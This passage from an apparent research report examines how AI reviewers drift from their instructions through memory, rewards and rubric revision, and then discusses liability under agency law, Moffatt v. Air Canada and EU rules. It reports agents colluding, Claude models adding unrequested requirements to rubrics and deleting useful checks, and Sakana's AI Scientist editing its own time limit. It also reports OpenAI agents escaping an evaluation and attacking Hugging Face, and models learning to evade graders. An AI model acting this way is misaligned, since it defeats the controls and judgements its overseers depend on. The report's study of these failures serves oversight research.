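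In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 11 newer models and 40 cases in the same four areas. They also tried adding a warning to the prompt. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across the models.

| Area | No memory | Memory | Memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
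| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory. Nine of the other ten models became less safe in all four areas, and GPT-5.2 became less safe in every area except finance, where it did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 had been vulnerable in the earlier study, so better training may be able to prevent the problem. The warning reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but had no effect on them in customer service, and it made two other models less safe in sales.

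The result is not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both studies. An AI model also judged which responses were unsafe. The sales figures are harder to interpret than the others, because most models already gave many unsafe answers without any memory. If the business's instructions ruled those answers out, that part of the gap between instructions and practice was there without memory.

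### Repeated rewards and imitation

In the customer-service experiment, a single high rating seems to have changed the agent's behaviour. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied what happens when rewards repeatedly favour a shortcut. Their agents solved mathematics problems and lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool or 0.2 for reasoning directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

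Using the tool therefore took an extra 0.5 points off the score. On an easy problem, it was worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2). On a hard problem, the threshold was 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5). The agents practised on easy problems, where skipping the tool usually made sense, and the researchers then tested whether they still used it on hard ones.

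The models used the tool less with practice. After five rounds, the small model Qwen3-4B reduced its use of the tool on hard problems from 45% to 25%. Two versions that the researchers had trained to use the tool started higher, at 59% and 57%, and fell to 29% and 17%. GPT-4.1-mini changed less, from 59% to 47%.

Accuracy on hard problems fell too. The ordinary Qwen model lost only 4.5 points even though it used the tool little more than half as often, which suggests that it had not needed the tool for many of the problems. The two trained versions lost 13 and 14 points and ended slightly behind the ordinary one. An AI oversight agent could make the same mistake if it learned from thousands of honest refund requests that checking order numbers was a waste of effort. Han and colleagues did not test this, and their agents were free to choose either method, so skipping the tool did not break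 a written rule.

The researchers tested imitation with groups of eight agents built on Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it fell by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

Training the agents not to collude worked at first. When four colluders were enough to succeed, it cut collusion from 77% to 57% or 36%, depending on the training method. But when only two or four colluders were needed, collusion increased from round to round. In one group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The three that had not colluded in the first round joined after seeing the others succeed, so they were not just repeating a choice that had worked for them.

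When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Experience could therefore strengthen the trained behaviour as well as weaken it, depending on which behaviour was rewarded. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their assigned side did so for all six rounds, while several untrained models broke their role increasingly often. This result fits poorly with the researchers' general conclusion that such training offers only limited protection.

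An overseer's work may not provide such clear rewards. The refund system gets no reward for approving a request unless the shop shows it customer ratings or lets it save complaints. The shop's choice about this feedback may heavily affect whether the system's standard changes.

### When the written standard moves

Experience can also change the instructions themselves. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after a study of people using EvalGen, a tool that helps them write criteria for grading AI outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define those criteria. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen.

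This differs from a supervisor's drift, where the written duty stays the same, and it isn't necessarily a fault. The shop's manager may not know what she means by a "suspicious" refund until she has looked at fifty of them. But if she keeps changing her mind as she reads, she will judge the first refund and the fiftieth by different standards, and she should probably recheck the first.

Principals can also ask an AI model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (*Rubrics Carry the Standard*, 2026) tested whether this improves the rubric. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems with known security faults, along with correct and flawed reports about them. Each rubric was a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass all of them. Claude models revised the rubrics for four rounds without seeing which reports were correct, and another Claude model then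 graded the reports.

One rubric written by a person initially passed 97% of the correct reports. After Claude Opus revised it, it passed 6% in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as including advice on how to fix the faults.

A second rubric, improved using reports already marked as correct or flawed, included an open question about whether the report had missed any other real weakness. This let it catch every omission that the rubric's author had not anticipated. Opus removed the question from nearly every rubric, in one case calling it vague, and the revised rubrics caught 25% of these omissions in one run and 8% in the other. Other Claude models kept the question but narrowed it or wrote the expected answer into it. Revision made the first rubric too strict and the second too lenient, in both cases by moving it closer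 to the reviser's idea of a good report.

The effect also appeared with human judgements of real texts. On a set of answers and summaries based on source documents, a rubric improved with human labels passed 71% of the faithful responses. One round of revision reduced this to 46%.

A principal who compared verdicts with the latest rubric would miss this problem. Three Claude models applied the rubrics almost identically, so their practice stayed close to the written duty while that duty moved away from what the principal wanted. NASA's engineers had likewise followed their launch procedure while accepting more and more damage under it.

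Asgari and colleagues infer that a rubric can come to reflect a model family's standard if that family both revises the rubric and produces the work being graded. For example, a model that tends to give advice might add a check for advice, and its reports would then pass more easily than equally correct reports that give none. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not compare how a family's work fared before and after that family revised the rubric. All the revisers and judges were Claude models, so other families might change a rubric in different ways.

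### Gates on edits to a rubric

The simplest precaution in the study was to let the model delete or merge checks but not add any. This preserved the results on the security reports. It worked less well on conversation summaries, where merging made some checks harder to pass.

Adding checks is risky because a report has to pass every one. A check that wrongly fails 5% of correct reports would not look particularly bad on its own, but with ten such checks, if their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass (0.95¹⁰).

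Asgari and colleagues also tried four gates, which decide whether to accept a proposed edit.

| Gate | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Rejects a whole revision if results worsen on cases with known answers | Misses damage that those cases don't cover |
| Provenance | Protects checks that came from people or labelled cases, and blocks new ones that fail most reports | Lets in bad checks that fail only a minority |
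| Credit and blame | Protects checks that do unique work, and blocks new ones that fail correct reports | Can't recognise the value of a check for a rare flaw |
| Combined | Applies the provenance freeze and the credit rules together | Can miss a protected check if the model rewrites it heavily |

The credit gate divides responsibility for each result among the checks that produced it. If a bad refund request fails both the shop's check for an order number and its check for a matching address, each check gets half the credit. If a second bad request fails only the order-number check, that check gets all the credit for that request. The gate then blocks deletion of the order-number check, because the second request would pass without it. Checks that fail a good request share the blame in the same way. This calculation is a special case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing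 a joint result among its contributors.

The method also shows that revision went wrong because the models deleted useful checks. Of the 186 checks they deleted from the security rubrics, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report.

The combined gate kept nine of the ten series of edits within 5 points of their starting quality. The regression gate also did fairly well, but it once accepted a revision that changed no verdict in its own test cases and cut the share of correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71%. On the conversation summaries, even the combined gate recovered only about half of the loss. Each comparison included only 24 to 36 correct security reports, so the large declines are more reliable than small differences between gates.

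Most of these gates depend on cases that somebody has already judged correctly. Asking the model to write its own test cases did not work, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard as the rubric and its judgments then matched them. The shop would therefore need a person to decide a sample of refunds before letting a model edit the rubric. None of the gates would stop the refund system's memory from changing how the system applied an unedited rubric.

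### The missing test of reviewers with memory

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes existing AI reviewers that keep their findings and a selection of past evaluations for later use. According to an earlier survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), remembering users' standards and feedback can keep judgements consistent over time. The experiments on working agents suggest that memory could have the opposite effect. Both could be true, because a note explaining what the manager means by "suspicious" might keep a reviewer's standard consistent, while a record of past exceptions might loosen it.

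Searches of research preprints found no test that followed a reviewer of this kind through a long series of cases. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a suitable method, though it was developed for AI office assistants and for agents that work directly on a user's computer.

They first showed why counting mistakes over time is not enough. An email assistant worked through an employee's emails from Enron, an American energy company, written before it collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

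To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the agent's memory at different stages and used each copy to answer the same set of requests. They kept the agent from adding these tests to its memory and ran the same requests with no memory for comparison. Violations caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. The order of the earlier interactions made less difference than their content.

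The shop could adapt this method to its refund system. It would choose 200 past requests, including many borderline ones, and have people decide which the rubric requires the system to hold. The system would judge all 200 before it had any memories. After every 500 live cases, the shop would copy the system's memory, have the system judge the same 200 requests using the copy, and then discard the copy. The system would also judge them with an empty memory. The rubric and the underlying model would have to stay the same throughout.

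The effect of memory after n live cases is then

effect(n) = error rate with memory − error rate without memory

Suppose the system should hold 100 of the 200 requests, and at the start it wrongly passes 5 of those 100. After 5,000 live cases, it wrongly passes 17 with its memory and 6 without. Memory therefore raises the error rate on these requests by 11 percentage points. The increase from 5 to 6 may be ordinary variation, which the shop could measure by running each test several times. If the system wrongly passed 17 both with and without its memory, memory would not explain the increase, and the shop should ask whether the developer had changed the model.

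This kind of test is easier to run on an AI reviewer than on people, because a human tester who has caught one planted command will probably watch for another. An AI reviewer can take the same test repeatedly without remembering it, as long as the shop discards the copy used in each run.

The test should also vary what the system keeps in memory. Customers will complain when the system holds a refund they deserve, but few will complain about a refund it should have held. A system that saves complaints may therefore collect mostly reasons to be lenient, even when most of its decisions are right. The shop could give one copy of the system only the complaints and another the complaints plus the results of random audits, then see whether the audits keep the second copy's standard steady.

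Another version could test for the moving baseline that let the invented pipe inspector accept ever deeper pits. One copy of the system would review borderline refunds that gradually get worse, and another would review the same refunds in random order. If order matters as little as it did for the office assistants, the two copies should end up with similar standards. If the system compares each case with the last exception it allowed, the first copy should become more lenient.

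A test would need to include more than one model. In Liu and colleagues' customer-service cases, ten models gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time when they had a misleading history in memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none.

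## Who is responsible when an AI oversight agent departs from its instructions

If the permit supervisor ignores her instructions, a court can hold her, her employer, or both liable. An AI reviewer has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that build, sell or use it. Some of the law on this is already in force, and the EU has adopted more that does not apply yet. Much legal writing about AI agents reasons by analogy from the law on human agents rather than describing law that has been adopted or is in force.

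### Why the law doesn't treat software as an agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control. AI companies use the same word for their products, but under US law an AI system is not an agent in this sense. According to a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus, but points out that "at present" leaves room for change and that the comment cites only one article in support.

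Suppose the online shop's refund system releases a £90 refund that it should have held under its rubric. If an employee had done this, the shop could ask whether the employee had actual or apparent authority. Because the system is software, the shop itself has released the refund, using a tool that worked badly. It might still recover the money if the customer lied, but it can't argue that the system acted on its own account.

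Some scholars would extend agency law to AI. Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to contradict their instructions. Chesterman objects that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Treating an AI system as an agent could therefore help a company avoid liability when the system departs from its instructions and causes harm, leaving the victim with a claim against software that has no assets. This objection seems strong while that remains true.

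Kolt uses agency law only to analyse the problem, and doubts that the usual remedies for unfaithful agents will work. Financial rewards may not change how an AI system behaves, it is unclear how anyone would punish it, and monitoring may be too slow. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats the law as a list of harms to prevent, but relies partly on engineering to do so, because AI agents are "fundamentally software". For example, the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems can limit what it can do.

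The principal can also be hard to identify. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour. The shop wrote the refund system's rubric, but another company trained the model.

### The Air Canada chatbot

At least one company has tried to avoid responsibility for what its software told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia heard a small claim from Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket's issue date, even if they had already flown. It also linked to the airline's written policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused the discount.

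Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the claim "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

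The Air Canada decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the chatbot was answering a customer, not overseeing anyone. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The chatbot contradicted the airline's policy, but the decision doesn't show whether anyone had instructed it to follow that policy.

The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada would apply fairly easily to a shop whose chatbot promises a refund and whose AI reviewer lets the promise through. The customer has relied on the shop's statement, and it makes no difference to her which system failed. Because the tribunal decided the case on negligence, a shop that had tested its reviewer thoroughly might have a better defence than Air Canada did. That defence would be weaker if nobody had checked what the reviewer was approving.

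### What the EU rules require, and from when

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in the gas supply.

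The refund system is probably not high-risk. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a customer-service agent mainly has to meet transparency and data-protection rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

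The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. It is not limited to high-risk systems. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until the same date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

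| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it | Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate and robust and, if it keeps learning, limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones | Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027 |
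| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### A reviewer that becomes more lenient

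Suppose that in 2028 a software company starts selling an AI reviewer that approves or refuses permits for welding on gas pipes, and a gas supplier in an EU country buys it. Its rubric requires it to refuse any permit without photographs from a site visit, and for several months it does. The supplier then lets it store past approvals. Some of these are for urgent repairs that a manager approved without photographs, and the reviewer starts to treat them as precedents. Within a year, it is approving most permits that lack photographs. Gas then ignites at a site nobody had visited and burns a welder.

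The reviewer's departure from its instructions is drift, because the rubric never changed. The reviewer would probably count as high-risk because its purpose is to protect people and equipment in the gas supply.

Under the AI Act, responsibility depends largely on whether the software company had planned for the memory. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the software company sold the reviewer with an optional memory, and had tested and documented its effects, the supplier only used a feature. The software company would then be responsible for limiting the risk that lenient approvals lead to more lenient approvals, at least if storing approvals counts as learning under Article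 15. If the supplier attached its own database to a reviewer designed to work without one, it has probably substantially modified the system.

The supplier has duties in either case. For example, if the provider's instructions told it to store only audited decisions, Article 26 would require it to comply. The supplier also has to monitor the reviewer, and even a small spot check should have revealed a year of permits without photographs.

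Nannini and colleagues regard this kind of memory as one of the hardest cases. EU product law was designed for distinct events such as software updates, but the reviewer changed a little with each stored approval, and nobody could say when it became a different product. They recommend saving copies of an agent's memory and settings at regular intervals, and reassessing the agent once its behaviour changes beyond a set threshold. The saved-memory test proposed earlier for the refund system would provide evidence of such a change.

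They also conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements and so cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market. This is their own interpretation, published in April 2026. Since the Omnibus, the conclusion can apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027.

The welder could claim under the Product Liability Directive without proving that anyone was careless, but he would have to show that the reviewer was defective and that the defect caused his burns. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* lists a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market as one of the factors in judging a defect. The software company therefore could not rely only on how strict the reviewer was when it was sold.

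Manufacturers have a defence if the defect arose later, but generally not if it came from software or a modification within their control. A memory feature that the software company supplied would probably be within its control. A database that the supplier added on its own might not be, and the supplier might then count as the manufacturer. The welder could also sue the supplier under national law, where the supplier's tolerance of the reviewer's habit could count against it.

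The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. If the shop's refund system wrongly released £50,000, the shop would have to rely on its contract with the provider. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the directive with a client who loses money because of an AI agent's financial advice, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

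### Why instructions are not enough

The gas supplier's rubric was clear, but the reviewer still departed from it. Nannini and colleagues argue that instructions alone cannot guarantee how an agent based on a language model will behave. The model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and the model may learn to do the same. Later training may also have rewarded it for getting past human or automated graders. The agent might then evade oversight even when its prompt forbids this.

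They conclude that some controls must be outside the model. An agent that summarises emails, for example, should have no technical means of sending or deleting them, regardless of its prompt. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research, tried to get around a control. When some of its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

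The conclusion is well supported, but AI oversight agents can ignore instructions without trying to evade anyone. The judges that named a winner when their rubric forbade it seem to have just counted the criteria each answer won.

Outside controls also help less with reviewers than with other agents. A reviewer has to be able to approve things, so its principal can't take that power away altogether. The gas supplier could use ordinary software to reject any permit without photographs before the reviewer saw it. But a fixed rule for deciding whether the photographs show a safe site would be much harder to write, and the supplier presumably wanted an AI reviewer to make judgements like this.

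### People who oversee the AI

Articles 14 and 26 rely on people to oversee the AI system. Those people are delegated supervisors too, and they can become less vigilant, as the testers who approved commands in Claude Code seem to have done.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. Highly reliable agents may be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people who rarely find a mistake become complacent.

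A company may hold an overseer responsible for an agent's failures without giving her enough time or authority to prevent them. Passi and Singh use an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for someone blamed in this way. They would divide responsibility between the builders, who should make agents' work easier to inspect and control, and the deployers, who should give overseers the training, time and authority they need. Their fieldwork helps show why oversight is difficult, but this kind of research is not designed to measure how quickly overseers' attention declines.

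Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. The Next Web reported his comments in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

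Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Brandwine gave no figures for the decline in attention, and Amazon sells AI services that are more attractive to customers if they need fewer human approvals. Naming a responsible person doesn't mean she could have prevented the harm. An engineer who deploys an AI reviewer usually has no say in how its developer trained it, so she could become a moral crumple zone herself.

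Amazon's position conflicts with the AI Act less than it might seem. Nannini and colleagues explain that Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision in advance, and the right form of oversight depends on the risk. Reviewing a dangerous welding permit after the work would be too late, so the gas supplier would need someone to confirm at least the riskiest permits beforehand. That person might also check five permits a day more carefully than 200.

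### Drift in AI companies

Companies that supply AI reviewers might also drift. In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that conditions found before the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters are present in AI development. Competition encourages companies to release models quickly, and each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer. Safety staff's concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release. AI companies also write and enforce many of their own safety rules, much as Boeing's employees did safety work for the regulator.

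If a provider's standards slipped in this way, its next update might give customers a more lenient reviewer even though their rubrics had not changed. The AI Act might not prevent this, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have not shown that AI companies are drifting. They describe their main contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical" and write that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and changes to companies' safety policies fit the theory, but they would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. Like Vaughan and Snook, Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended badly. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That was a serious failure of containment, but it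 doesn't show that OpenAI's standards had loosened over time.

They suggest testing the theory by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies with the events around them. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but if deviance is becoming normal, they should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive. Researchers could begin with published policies, without access to internal records. They would have to decide in advance which events count, because a rival's release and a new safety finding can easily come in the same month.
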